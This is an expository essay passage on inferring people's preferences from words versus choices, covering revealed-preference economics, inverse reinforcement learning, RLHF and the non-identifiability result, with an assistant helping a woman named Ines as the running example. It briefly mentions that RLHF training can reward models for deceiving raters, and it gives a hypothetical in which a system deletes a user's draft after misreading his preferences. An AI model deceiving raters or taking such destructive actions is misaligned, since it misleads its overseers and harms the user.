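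People sometimes form a preference while they are answering a question about it. Burone and Leitner (2025) asked three groups of people whether they would pay certain sums for better health, starting each group at a different sum. The starting sum influenced how much people said they would pay. If everyone had arrived with a figure in mind, the starting sum shouldn't have mattered, so at least some people must have worked one out on the spot.

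Asking for Lisbon may have made Ines want it more definitely than she had before, and the feeling may have faded by breakfast. An assistant should therefore take a wish more seriously if she has repeated it over several weeks and in different words. It should also word its own questions carefully, because "Shall I send the Lisbon form tonight?" could nudge her towards yes, much as the starting sum nudged the people in the experiment. "What would you like to do about the form?" leaves more of the answer to her.

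### What a stranger's prayer is worth

Surveys can also use real money to measure how much people value things they seldom buy. In *The value of thoughts and prayers*, Thunström and Noy (2019) measured what people would pay to receive a stranger's prayer, or to avoid one. According to their trial registration (Noy and Thunstrom, 2018), they recruited 482 Christians, atheists and agnostics in North Carolina in the weeks after Hurricane Florence. Each person described a recent hardship and received $5. They then offered each person one of four things, chosen at random: a prayer from a Christian stranger, a prayer from a priest, or supportive thoughts from a Christian or an atheist stranger.

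Each person made 13 choices between one sum of money with the gesture and a different sum without it. Someone who chose $4.50 without an atheist's thoughts over $5 with them was giving up 50 cents to avoid them. A computer then picked one of the 13 choices at random and carried it out, so people had a reason to answer truthfully every time.

Most of the average values below come from the university's announcement, *Economists find mixed values of 'thoughts and prayers'* (2019), and those for the atheist stranger come from Why Evolution Is True's *Thoughts and prayers* (2019). A minus sign means people would pay to avoid the gesture.

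| What the person would receive | Christians | Atheists and agnostics |
|---|---|---|
| Prayer from a priest | $7.17 | −$1.66 |
| Prayer from a Christian stranger | $4.36 | −$3.54 |
| Thoughts from a Christian stranger | $3.27 | −$2.02 |
| Thoughts from an atheist stranger | −$1.52 | $0.33 |

The highest average is more than the $5 anyone had to spend, probably because this kind of list of choices has no upper limit, so researchers must assign a value to people who would give up everything on offer. When Thunström and Noy capped the values at $5 in either direction in their 2022 study, Christians valued a Christian stranger's prayer at $2.34 on average, and non-believers would pay $1.56 to avoid it. The pattern held, but the dollar figures depend on how researchers treat people at the ends of the scale.

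A critic of religion, writing on the blog Why Evolution Is True, complained that the 2019 paper described its methods too briefly and relied on a loose standard of statistical significance for the −$1.52. The critic also asked why non-believers would pay to avoid something they think has no effect. The dollar amount doesn't show why, but in 2022 Thunström and Noy asked people for their reasons and found that those who disliked the prayer mostly thought praying was a waste of time. The dislike was especially strong among people who took offence at religion.

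People also disagreed a good deal more than the averages suggest. In the 2022 study, 56 of the 166 non-believers put a positive value on the prayer. If an assistant knew only that its user was an agnostic and guessed that she wouldn't want a neighbour's prayers, it would be wrong about a third of the time. People also cared who sent the gesture as well as what it was, so Ines might care whether she got the interview through God or through her laptop.

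### What only words can express

People can explain why they want something, and their reasons often determine what would help them. Among the Christians in the 2022 study who valued the prayer, 82% believed that God would ease their emotional pain, and 36% expected material help. The non-believers who valued it expected nothing from God. One of them liked that someone was acknowledging the hardship. A believer and an agnostic could easily have given up the same $2 for the prayer, but a kind letter might serve the agnostic just as well, while the believer would still want the prayer.

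People's words can also express ideals they fail to live up to. Suppose a woman says she goes to church every week, but her phone shows that she goes once a month. An assistant that learned only from her phone might start booking her brunches on Sunday mornings. Her claim was inaccurate, but it may still be good evidence of how she would like to spend her Sundays. An assistant that took it seriously would keep the time free.

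Many wants depend on conditions that have never been tested. Ines may want the job only if her sister can look after their mother, and none of her choices so far would show this. Augustine recalled that as a young man he had prayed for chastity, "but not yet". Someone who saw only his conduct at the time would have concluded that he didn't want chastity at all, and someone who heard only the first half of the prayer would have thought he wanted it immediately.

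Refusals are the hardest preferences to infer from what people do, because people can refuse things that nobody has offered them yet. The non-believers in North Carolina could pay to avoid a prayer only because two researchers had put that option on a list. Anywhere else they would have had to say "Please don't pray for me". If Ines tells the assistant never to send anything in her name until she has read it, she settles thousands of cases in advance. The assistant could not have learned this from her earlier choices, since nobody else could send mail for her before she had an assistant. Her instruction should not be discounted for being easy to give, as economists discount a promise to pay, because she is withholding her permission. The assistant has to respect that whether or not it thinks she would be glad to have the form sent.

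## What revealed preferences can show

One advantage of choices over wishes and prayers is that the person has to give something up. If Ines pays €40 for a Portuguese lesson, she no longer has the €40. Economists have spent almost ninety years working out how much they can learn about people's preferences from choices like this, without asking them.

### Do the choices fit together?

To define preferences by choices, Samuelson needed a rule for telling which choices could come from a stable ranking. Economists now call it the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone buys a bundle of goods, x, when she could have afforded a different bundle, y, the axiom requires that she never buy y when she could afford x.

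Consider a shopper who goes to the same bakery in two different weeks, between which the prices change.

| | Week 1: rolls €1, cakes €2 | Week 2: rolls €2, cakes €1 |
|---|---|---|
| One roll and two cakes | €5 (she buys this) | €4 |
| Two rolls and one cake | €4 | €5 (she buys this) |

In each week she could have had the other bundle for less. Each bundle is therefore revealed preferred to the other, and no stable ranking fits both purchases. Liking the two bundles equally wouldn't explain her choices, because she could then have bought the cheaper one each time and spent the spare euro on something extra. Her purchases don't show why she chose as she did. She may have had a guest with a sweet tooth in the first week, or she may never look at the prices.

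The weak axiom only compares purchases in pairs, so a longer record can pass it and still be circular. For example, a shopper might buy A when she could afford B, B when she could afford C, and C when she could afford A. The generalised axiom (GARP) rules out circles of any length in which at least one purchase cost more than the alternative she passed over.

In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this test is sufficient. His theorem, which *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) states in its modern form, applies to any finite record of prices and purchases. If the record obeys GARP, at least one ranking makes everything the shopper bought the best she could afford. If it doesn't, no such ranking exists, assuming she would always like a little more of something.

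The theorem also gives a way to find the ranking. For each shopping trip, an economist looks for a utility u for the bundle she bought and a positive number λ, which *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) interprets as the value to her of extra income at the time. The second bundle can't beat the first by more than its extra cost in week 1 would justify, and the same must hold the other way round in week 2. For the bakery this gives

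u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ × (4 − 5)  and  u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂ × (4 − 5).

Since both λs are positive, u₂ must be smaller than u₁ and u₁ smaller than u₂, which is impossible. When a record passes the test, suitable numbers exist, and the economist can build a complete utility function from them.

The function captures only the order of her preferences, not their strength. Many different rankings usually fit the same record. According to *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), they are all sure to rank one purchase above another only if the record reveals that preference, directly or through a chain of other purchases. The theorem also doesn't show that she had any such ranking in mind.

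Passing the test can also be meaningless. *Price Heterogeneity as a Source of Heterogeneous Demand* (2022) cites a result by the economist Hal Varian that if the record leaves out how much a buyer bought of even one good, no set of purchases can fail the test. An assistant that sees Ines's card payments but not what she buys with cash is in much the same position. It could always find a ranking that fits what it has seen, however erratic her choices were.

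### From "she chose it" to "she wants it"

Even a perfectly consistent record consists only of choices. To get from there to what someone wants, an observer has to reason roughly like this:

1. She chose A when she could have had B.
2. People choose whichever option they want more.
3. So she wants A more than B.

The second step is true only if she knew about both options, had correct beliefs about them, made no mistake, and was choosing for herself, none of which appears in the record.

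People often don't know what they could have had. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) note in *How are Preferences Revealed?* that 8,454 mutual funds were registered in the United States at the end of 2005. Someone who put her savings in one of them almost certainly hadn't considered and rejected all the others. Similarly, if Ines books a flight from the first page of results, her choice doesn't show what she would think of a better one on page six.

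False beliefs cause more trouble because the person seems to have chosen deliberately. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would be badly wrong about what Sam will do next. Beck cites Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, among others, for the general point that an observer can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the person believes. The problem also arises with larger decisions. Beshears and colleagues report that workers, on average, rated their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so a worker who puts her whole pension into those shares may be trying to avoid risk.

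Sometimes an observer can work out the false belief from other choices. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) describes a woman who bets on coin flips. When she hasn't seen any flips, she takes whichever bet pays more on average. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails for one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. She evidently believes that after a run of one result, the other is more likely.

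Now suppose that after three heads she is offered two gambles with fruit. One pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails, and the other pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. She takes the first, even though the second pays more fruit either way. If she expects tails, she is choosing four oranges over five apples, so she must like oranges better. An observer who assumed that her beliefs were correct would have missed this. Kőszegi and Rabin's own analysis assumes that she doesn't value money differently depending on how a coin lands. This kind of analysis is now fairly common. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes how economists increasingly model people's welfare together with whatever leads them to choose unwisely, including wrong beliefs.

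People also make mistakes about things they know. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) give the example of American visitors to Britain who know that traffic comes from the right but look left and step into the road. Their action doesn't show that they want to be run over. Other mistakes are harder for an observer to recognise, so it helps to ask the person. In an experiment in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022), people first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed the choices to fit the rule. For those people, at least, the original choices were a poor guide to what they wanted.

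Finally, someone may not be choosing for her own benefit. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, illustrated this with the prisoner's dilemma. Two suspects would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, but both would do better if neither confessed than if both did. Suppose they both keep quiet because they think it is the decent thing to do. An observer who went only by their choices would conclude that each cared more about the other's sentence than about his own, when each may want to go home but be following a moral rule.

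Kőszegi and Rabin add that choosing to give doesn't show whether a person is glad to have been given the choice. A woman who gives whenever someone asks may enjoy giving, or she may give because she would feel guilty refusing, and wish people would stop asking. Her record would look the same in both cases. If an assistant noticed that Ines always gives to charity appeals and started showing her more of them, she would probably keep giving, and the assistant might never find out if the appeals were making her miserable.

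### If a preference is only a summary

Some economists would reply that these objections miss the point of their theory. As they use the word, "Ines prefers A to B" just means that she chooses A in certain circumstances where she could have B. The statement summarises a pattern in her behaviour and implies nothing about her mind. Beck explains that an economist who holds this view can still be describing her tastes when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine, because she uses the word in its technical sense only at work.

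The view appeals to economists because they mostly have data on choices, and it spares them a step of inference that could go wrong. It also lets them avoid taking sides between rival psychological theories and apply the same model to people who decide in quite different ways. Hédoin, in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, examines a modern version whose defenders consider Sen's objections harmless.

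Beck thinks that defining preferences as choices fails even for economics. Economists often explain choices by preferences, and this definition makes those explanations circular, since "she ordered the falafel because she preferred it" would mean that she ordered it because she ordered it. He also argues that economists could keep most of the definition's advantages by treating preferences as mental states and defining them by what they do, such as combining with beliefs to produce choices. They could then leave it to others to discover how the brain does this.

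Whatever economists decide, an assistant needs more than a summary of past choices. A tobacco company can use past sales to plan next month's production without caring whether its customers wish they could stop, but an assistant helping one of those customers has to care. It also has to act in situations the person has never faced, where the pattern may not continue. "Sam ate a spoonful of wasabi" is a correct summary, but an assistant that therefore added wasabi to Sam's shopping list would be making a mistake that anyone who knew about the avocado could have prevented.

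### The smoker, the believer and the unfinished form

Beshears and colleagues cite a US government survey from 2000 in which 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit. Their purchases alone would suggest that they wanted to smoke. But 41% of smokers had also stopped for at least a day during the previous year in a failed attempt to quit, so their actions conflicted with each other as well as with their words. A woman might throw away a full packet on Sunday because she wants to quit, then buy another on Tuesday.

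She may also have started smoking because she didn't understand what craving would be like. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a study in which long-term heroin addicts said, with real money at stake, how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who had recently had a dose offered significantly less than those who were going without, even though both groups were choosing for the same future situation and had years of experience with it. A sixteen-year-old who has never been addicted to anything probably underestimates craving even more.

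None of this proves that the smoker really wants to quit. Some people will have given the survey answers they thought they should give. But buying cigarettes on Tuesday is good evidence only that she wants one that day, not that she wants to be smoking in a year. If she asks her assistant to stop suggesting cigarettes with the groceries, her purchase history is no reason to refuse.

Suppose next that Ines has a devout aunt who often says that heaven will be far better than anything on earth. She also takes her blood pressure tablets every morning and looks both ways before crossing the road. A strict believer in revealed preference might conclude that she doesn't mean what she says about heaven.

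But the aunt chooses each morning whether to take a tablet, and has never had a choice between heaven and earth. She probably believes that God decides when she dies and that it would be a sin to hurry. She may also want to stay for other people's sake. Paul writes to the Philippians that he would like to depart and be with Christ, which is far better, but that they need him to stay alive. People can prefer heaven without ever getting to choose it, and for preferences like this, words may be the only evidence.

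Kőszegi and Rabin use a stranger example to show that choices alone can't settle what is good for someone. Imagine a person who always chooses cake over a painful early death when she can have either, but who would be happiest if death were her only option. She would make the same choices as everyone else. Offering her a choice between having both options and having only death wouldn't reveal the difference, because she wants death to be imposed on her. Nobody is like this, but we know that from common sense, not from watching people choose cake. (Researchers have proved a related result about learning algorithms, that behaviour alone doesn't determine a reward function.) The aunt's assistant needs only the same common sense to see that her praise of heaven is no reason to stop reminding her about the tablets.

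Ines's delay over the form closely resembles a pattern that Beshears and colleagues report among the employees of one company. Two-thirds of those who answered a survey said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of these planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did.

A simple model shows how someone can want a thing and keep putting it off. In the version that Beshears and colleagues give, a task costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and the person gives anything that isn't immediate half its full weight. If the task is the form and a period is a day, then on Monday the idea of doing it on Tuesday looks good to Ines:

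−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1.

When Tuesday evening comes, the effort is immediate and only the benefit is still to come:

−4 + ½ × 6 = −1.

So Ines leaves the form until Wednesday, when the same thing happens. Someone like this could go on for three weeks, sincerely meaning to finish it the next day. But the draft would look the same if she had lost interest in Lisbon and not bothered to delete it, so the unfinished form is weak evidence either way. The assistant would learn more if she turned down an evening out to work on it, or if the employer offered her an interview and she ignored the email.

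### Choices that hold however the options are presented

Bernheim and Rangel propose a way to use a person's choices without claiming to know what she really wants. They look for comparisons on which her choices never conflict. Roughly, x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the "ancillary conditions". By this they mean features of the situation that may influence a choice but shouldn't count in judging the result, such as the order of the options, which of them is the default, and when she has to decide.

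If Ines picks the aisle seat whether the airline lists it first or last, and whether she books early or at the gate, the assistant can book her an aisle seat. But if she takes whichever seat the website has already selected, her choices don't show where she wants to sit.

Bernheim and Rangel's criterion has two useful properties. Its comparisons never form a circle, even when the underlying choices do. It also never overrules the person, in the sense that it never ranks what she picks from a set of options below something else in that set. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other criterion with the second property settles more comparisons.

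However, this test often gives no answer. Suppose that on Wednesday Ines moves a lunch to keep Saturday morning free for the form, and on Saturday she goes swimming instead. Her choices conflict, so neither the form nor the swim is unambiguously chosen. Some people would trust Wednesday's choice because she made it calmly and in advance, while others would trust Saturday's because only then could she feel what a free morning was worth. Bernheim and Rangel say that choices alone can't resolve this.

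Ines can't settle the question herself by choosing which of her choices should count, because she would have to make that choice at some particular time. If she made it on Wednesday or earlier, it would be another decision at a distance, the kind in dispute. One could ask her to choose again between that choice and the others, and so on without end.

Choices can also conflict when no delay is involved. In an example that Bernheim and Rangel base loosely on a well-known experiment, a man can take a jar of jam or nothing. He takes strawberry whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty flavours. Perhaps he likes strawberry best and found thirty jars overwhelming, or perhaps taking nothing was best for him that day, and their criterion doesn't rule out either.

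More data don't necessarily make a person's preferences clearer. In Bernheim and Rangel's approach, counting a wider range of situations doesn't resolve a comparison that was already in conflict, and it may make one that seemed clear unclear. An assistant that had seen only Ines's Wednesday choices would have concluded that her preference was settled.

Their remedy is to leave out choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. If a man chooses differently when part of the description is in writing, and it turns out that the room was too dark to read in, they would go by the choice he made when someone read everything aloud. The evidence for leaving a choice out can come from psychology or brain science, or from the man himself, if he says that he overlooked something. So although the theory rests on choices, it has to consult people's words to decide which choices to use.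 (Robert Sugden and his co-authors, in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), object to attempts to reconstruct what people would have chosen without their mistakes.)

### When to distrust a choice

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions under which people's choices are especially likely to differ from their real interests. They draw mostly on research into savings and investments. The table adds an example of each condition from Ines's life.

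| Condition | Some of the evidence | An example for Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice: the person accepts a default | At four companies, 25–43% of new employees had joined the pension plan after six months if they had to opt in, and 86–96% if they had to opt out | The form stays unsent unless she does something |
| Complexity | Each ten extra funds on a plan's menu went with a fall of 1.5 to 2 percentage points in the share of employees taking part | She picks the first of forty health insurance policies |
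| Little personal experience | New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones | She has never moved abroad |
| Marketing by others | Fees on funds that track the same share index differed about tenfold, and differences in service didn't explain it | She buys the language course with the most advertisements |
| Costs and benefits at different times | Most smokers said they wanted to quit | The form is tedious tonight and the job is months away |

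The credit card figures also show how choices can become better evidence with experience. Each time people paid a fee, they were about a third less likely to pay it again the following month. Most of the new customers who paid late fees were still learning how to avoid them, so their payments didn't show that they thought paying late was worth $30. What they did after a few years is a better guide to what they wanted.

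Beshears and colleagues still treat choices as evidence of what people want, but recommend combining several kinds of evidence, such as the choices of experienced people and the choices people make when there is no default. They would also give some weight to what people say. They accept that people can misstate their preferences without consequence, but think it would be strange to infer someone's real preferences without considering her own view of them. People can also report how confident they are. In one study, investors who had chosen low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than those who had chosen expensive ones.

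By these standards, Ines's lunch orders are good evidence. She chooses for herself from a short menu she knows well, and she finds out within minutes whether she likes the food. If she has ordered the fish every Friday for a year, the assistant can fairly assume that she likes it, at least when she asks for her usual lunch. Her three weeks of inaction on the Lisbon form meet at least three of the five conditions for distrust, because doing nothing is the default, she has never lived abroad, and the effort comes long before any reward. That inaction shouldn't count for much against her prayer.

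## How learning algorithms infer wants from words and choices

Ines's prayer is some evidence that she wants the job in Lisbon, and the unfinished form is weak evidence that she doesn't. An assistant that has noticed both needs a way to weigh them. Machine learning researchers have developed methods for this, most of which rely on the same formula for how people choose.

### The noisily rational chooser

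In reinforcement learning, an engineer gives a system a reward function, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system watches a person act and looks for the reward function that best explains what she did. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first algorithms for this in 2000. A system that has learned a driver's goals, and not only how she moves the wheel, can plan a route on roads she has never driven.

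Early versions of these algorithms assumed that people always do what is best by their own reward function. Suppose Ines orders fish on fifty Fridays and pasta on two. Under that assumption, she must like the two dishes exactly equally, which is hard to believe when she orders fish so much more often.

Most researchers therefore model people as noisily rational. Such a person usually picks the better option, and she is more likely to slip when little depends on it. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that she picks option c as

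P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′)).

Here r(c) is the reward she would get from c, and the sum runs over every option c′ she had. β measures how reliably she picks what is best for her. Suppose fish is worth 2 to Ines and pasta 1. With β = 0 she chooses at random, with β = 1 she orders fish 73% of the time, and with β = 3 she orders it 95% of the time.

These percentages depend only on β multiplied by the difference in reward. Someone who chooses fish fifty times out of fifty-two might care a lot and choose carelessly, or care a little and choose very carefully. Either way, the assistant can tell which dish she prefers, but it can't tell from these choices alone whether her preference is strong enough to justify interrupting her.

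To work backwards from a choice to a reward function, the system uses Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) × P(r).

A Bayesian learning algorithm starts with a probability distribution P(r) over reward functions that might describe what a person wants. After she makes a choice, it weights each function's probability by how well that function predicted the choice.

Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the pattern of choices you should expect if you assume that a person's choices are good enough on average and assume as little else as possible. But people also repeat the same mistakes, and the formula doesn't account for that. Ines has avoided the form on about twenty evenings. Someone who wanted to finish it and only slipped now and then would have finished it by now, so a system that treats mistakes as random will infer that she doesn't want to.

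### Treating words as choices

A sentence has no reward, so the formula doesn't obviously apply to words. Jeon and colleagues apply it by treating an utterance as a choice among the things the person could have said. For any kind of behaviour, they need the set of options she had, whether or not anyone laid them out for her, and a "grounding" that links each option to something the robot might do. They use "robot" loosely, as much of this literature does, for any artificial agent.

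| What the person does | What she could have done instead | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two routes | Pick the other | The route she picked is probably better |
| Pushes the robot's arm as it moves | Push it some other way | The path that results is better than other altered paths |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | Stopping is better than what it was about to do |
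| Says "Avoid the rug" | Give a different instruction | Routes off the rug are better, on average, than those another instruction would allow |
| Has left a carpet untrodden | Walk on it | She would rather nobody walked on it |

An algorithm can improve on a literal reading by considering what else the person could have said. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could comply by never moving again, but a person who wanted it to stay still would probably have told it to, so the formula makes that reading unlikely. The kind of response a person chooses can also be informative. If she turned the robot off when she could have corrected it, its plan was probably beyond correcting.

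The method combines several pieces of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, which is valid if the pieces are independent once you know what the person wants. The robot can also work out which kind of evidence to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the start, and comparisons were better later for settling the details.

All this works well for instructions, but the grounding is easy to get wrong for a prayer, because "let me have Lisbon" doesn't describe anything the assistant could do. A careless designer might link the prayer to the nearest available action, sending the form. The formula would then score the prayer as though Ines had picked "send the form" from a menu.

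Jeon and colleagues distinguish between what people communicate on purpose and what they "leak", and their method learns from both in the same way. That is reasonable if the only question is what a person wants. But the formula doesn't represent whom the person was talking to or what they have allowed, so a designer who cares about authorisation has to add that information separately.

### A stated goal as a clue

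Engineers state what they want when they write a reward function, and they leave things out, just as the traveller did when she ordered the cheapest flight. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat even this explicit statement as evidence of what the engineer wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on ground that has only grass and dirt. Later the robot meets lava, which she never thought about, so her reward function gives lava no penalty and the robot drives into it.

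Their robot instead asks which true goals could have led Alice to write what she wrote, given where she expected to use it. They assume that she was more likely to write a reward function the better the resulting behaviour would have been, by her real standards, on the test ground. In symbols, the probability that she wrote w̃ when she really wanted w* is proportional to

exp(β × the true value, by w*, of what a robot following w̃ would do on the test ground).

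There was no lava on the test ground, so a goal that forbids lava and a goal that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. The robot has to consider both equally likely, whichever one Alice wrote. It then plans for the worst of the goals that are still plausible, so it goes round the lava. In simulations this robot ran into lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava.

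The same reasoning applies to the traveller who asked for the "cheapest" flight. She was probably thinking of ordinary itineraries, and someone who hates long layovers would have made the same request when choosing among those. Her request is therefore no evidence that she would accept an extremely long layover.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst, avoiding everything its designer didn't foresee, will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They would rather have it go back and ask. The method also can't infer a goal that the robot never considered possible.

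### What a rater's click records

Most chatbot users have seen the results of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the last stage of the dominant way to train AI assistants. Developers first train a model to predict text and to imitate good answers. Paid annotators then compare pairs of answers, usually to the same conversation, and mark the better one by criteria such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The developers fit a reward function to these comparisons and train the model to score well on it.

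Comparisons use the formula above with two options. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, then with β = 1 the fitted reward for A is about 1 higher than the reward for B.

A rater who compares two answers is judging them by the developer's guidelines, much as a judge scores a dive at a competition. She might mark a cautious answer as better because the guidelines ask for caution, but want a blunt one when she has a question of her own. Her choice resembles a revealed preference in that she picks between options without being asked to describe what she likes. But it is more like a survey answer in that she doesn't live with the result. If the answer she picks advises someone to resign, she doesn't lose her own salary, and she is paid the same whichever answer she marks.

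Such a score has some of the weaknesses of both survey answers and choices. The rater gives up nothing by giving it, as with a survey answer, and it is only as reliable as her beliefs, as with a choice. Just as Sam mistook the wasabi for avocado cream, a rater can mistake a confidently stated error for a good answer. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that training on such ratings can reward a model for deceiving people.

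Pooling the ratings also hides disagreement between raters, because the formula treats it as noise. Suppose 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B. The formula scores A about 0.4 higher than B, the same gap it would give for one person who slightly prefers A and often picks B by mistake.

Laidlaw and colleagues, who favour a rival method, also object that RLHF usually rates one reply at a time. A clarifying question looks unhelpful beside a complete answer, even when the question would have led to a better answer two turns later. This might be one reason the best agent in the phone benchmark asked for fewer than half of the details only the user could supply, though the benchmark can't show this.

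An assistant trained this way arrives in Ines's kitchen having learned what raters approve of. It still has to find out about Ines.

### A calculation for Ines

Suppose the assistant starts by assuming a 50% chance that she wants the job. It then considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if she wanted the job and if she didn't. The numbers here are invented because nobody has measured how often people pray for jobs they don't want.

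| Evidence | Probability if she wants the job | Probability if she doesn't | Chance that she wants it, after this evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| She prays for the job | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |
| The form is unfinished after three weeks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The same, if fear often delays people who want a job | 0.5 | 0.6 | 63% |

The prayer is twice as likely if she wants the job, so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67%. In the third row, the unfinished form is only a third as likely if she wants the job, so the odds fall to 2:3, or 40%. The last row replaces the third and assumes that people who want a job often put off applying because they are afraid of failing. The delay is then nearly as likely whether or not she wants the job, so the odds fall only from 2:1 to 5:3, or about 63%.

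The assistant has the same prayer and the same form in both cases, so whether it concludes that she probably wants the job depends on what it assumed about fear, and it can't get that assumption from the form.

It still has to decide what to do. Count a submission as +10 if she wants the job and −10 if she doesn't. Doing nothing counts as 0, and asking costs 1 because it interrupts her. If p is the probability that she wants the job, the expected values are:

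Send without asking: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Ask, and send only if she says yes: 10p − 1

Do nothing: 0

Asking is the best option when p is between 10% and 90%. At 40%, asking is worth 3 and sending is worth −2. At 63%, asking is worth about 5.3 and sending about 2.5. The assistant should ask in both cases, so the assumption about fear doesn't affect the decision, even though it changed the estimate so much.

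This assumes her answer is reliable. If she gives the right answer only 90% of the time, because she is tired or wants to please, the range in which asking is best shrinks to 20% to 80%. If she is right 60% of the time or less, asking is never the best choice.

Multiplying the evidence also assumed that the prayer and the delay are independent, given whether she wants the job. They may not be, because someone who is frightened of a form might well pray more and write less, which would make the two facts partly the same evidence. Repetition makes this worse. If Ines says the same prayer on ten nights and the assistant doubles the odds each time, it ends up over 99.9% sure before it looks at the form. But most of the later prayers are habit, so they should change the odds much less than the first.

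Above 90% confidence, the calculation favors sending the form without asking, because it gives a correct guess the same value as a submission she approved. Suppose she would mind an application going out unasked, even for a job she wanted, so that a correct guess is worth 8 to her instead of 10. Asking is then better than sending at every level of confidence, including certainty. The same holds whenever not being asked lowers the value of a correct guess by more than 1 point, the amount she loses by being interrupted.

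### One record and three explanations

The assistant couldn't see how fear affects Ines, so it had to guess. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a longer record wouldn't remove the need to guess.

They split a person into two parts, a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns what she wants into what she does. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. Her behaviour is p(R). Now suppose a system already knows what Ines would do in every possible situation, so that further watching would teach it nothing. At least three explanations fit:

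- She wants what R describes, and she plans sensibly to get it.
- She wants the exact opposite, −R, and her planning is so perverse that she always does what is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing at all, and just does what she does.

The second works because the two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R). The third uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces her behaviour. That planner can be paired with any reward function, so her behaviour rules none of them out.

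Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by taking the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and the rule works badly by that measure. Most people would call the first explanation much simpler and the other two absurd, but adding two minus signs makes a program barely longer, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple. The explanation on which she wants nothing is close to the simplest possible, because it needs only a description of her behaviour, which any explanation has to reproduce anyway.

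The true explanation is probably longer, because it would have to describe her biases in detail, including their size. In one study, thinking about an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for things, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need to include facts like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true explanation is longer but don't prove it. They also assume a reasonable programming language, because somebody could invent one in which the true explanation had a one-character name.

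The stakes are high if a system acts on what it infers. A result that builds on earlier work shows that, whatever the system does, its conduct would be at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

Asking Ines doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because her answer is another action the assistant has to interpret. The perverse Ines, who dreads Lisbon and always acts against her own wishes, would also say "Yes, please send it." To learn from the answer, the assistant has to assume that people usually say what they want, and it can't establish this by watching them talk.

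### Ways around the problem

People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to show that people share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions", and they think a system could manage with quite a small set of them. Some evidence might also come from how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call. She may want Bob's money, or she may have misjudged who holds the better cards and want to flatter him by letting him win. The two aims are exact opposites in this hand, but examining how she decided could show which she has. With a human, though, someone would first have to know what the processes in her brain represent.

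Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make fewer assumptions. In their example, a graduate student allows a month for a paper that he expects to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A system that attributes this to a preference for immediate pleasure might infer that he enjoys writing late at night. It could then delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

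They had a neural network learn the planner from examples. To get around the impossibility result, they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. They also assumed either that she is close to rational or that the system knows what she wanted in some cases. They tested this on simulated agents moving around a grid, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The system inferred what each agent wanted and planned a route on its behalf, and the researchers compared the reward from that route with the highest reward possible.

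| What the system assumed | Share of the possible reward, averaged over all the agents |
|---|---|
| The agent is perfectly rational | 67% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 80% |
| Learn the planner, knowing the true reward in some cases | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting from a rational one | 85–86% |
| Learn the planner with neither kind of help | About 0% |

The last row is roughly what we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. Without a starting point, the system had no basis for choosing a reward function over its opposite.

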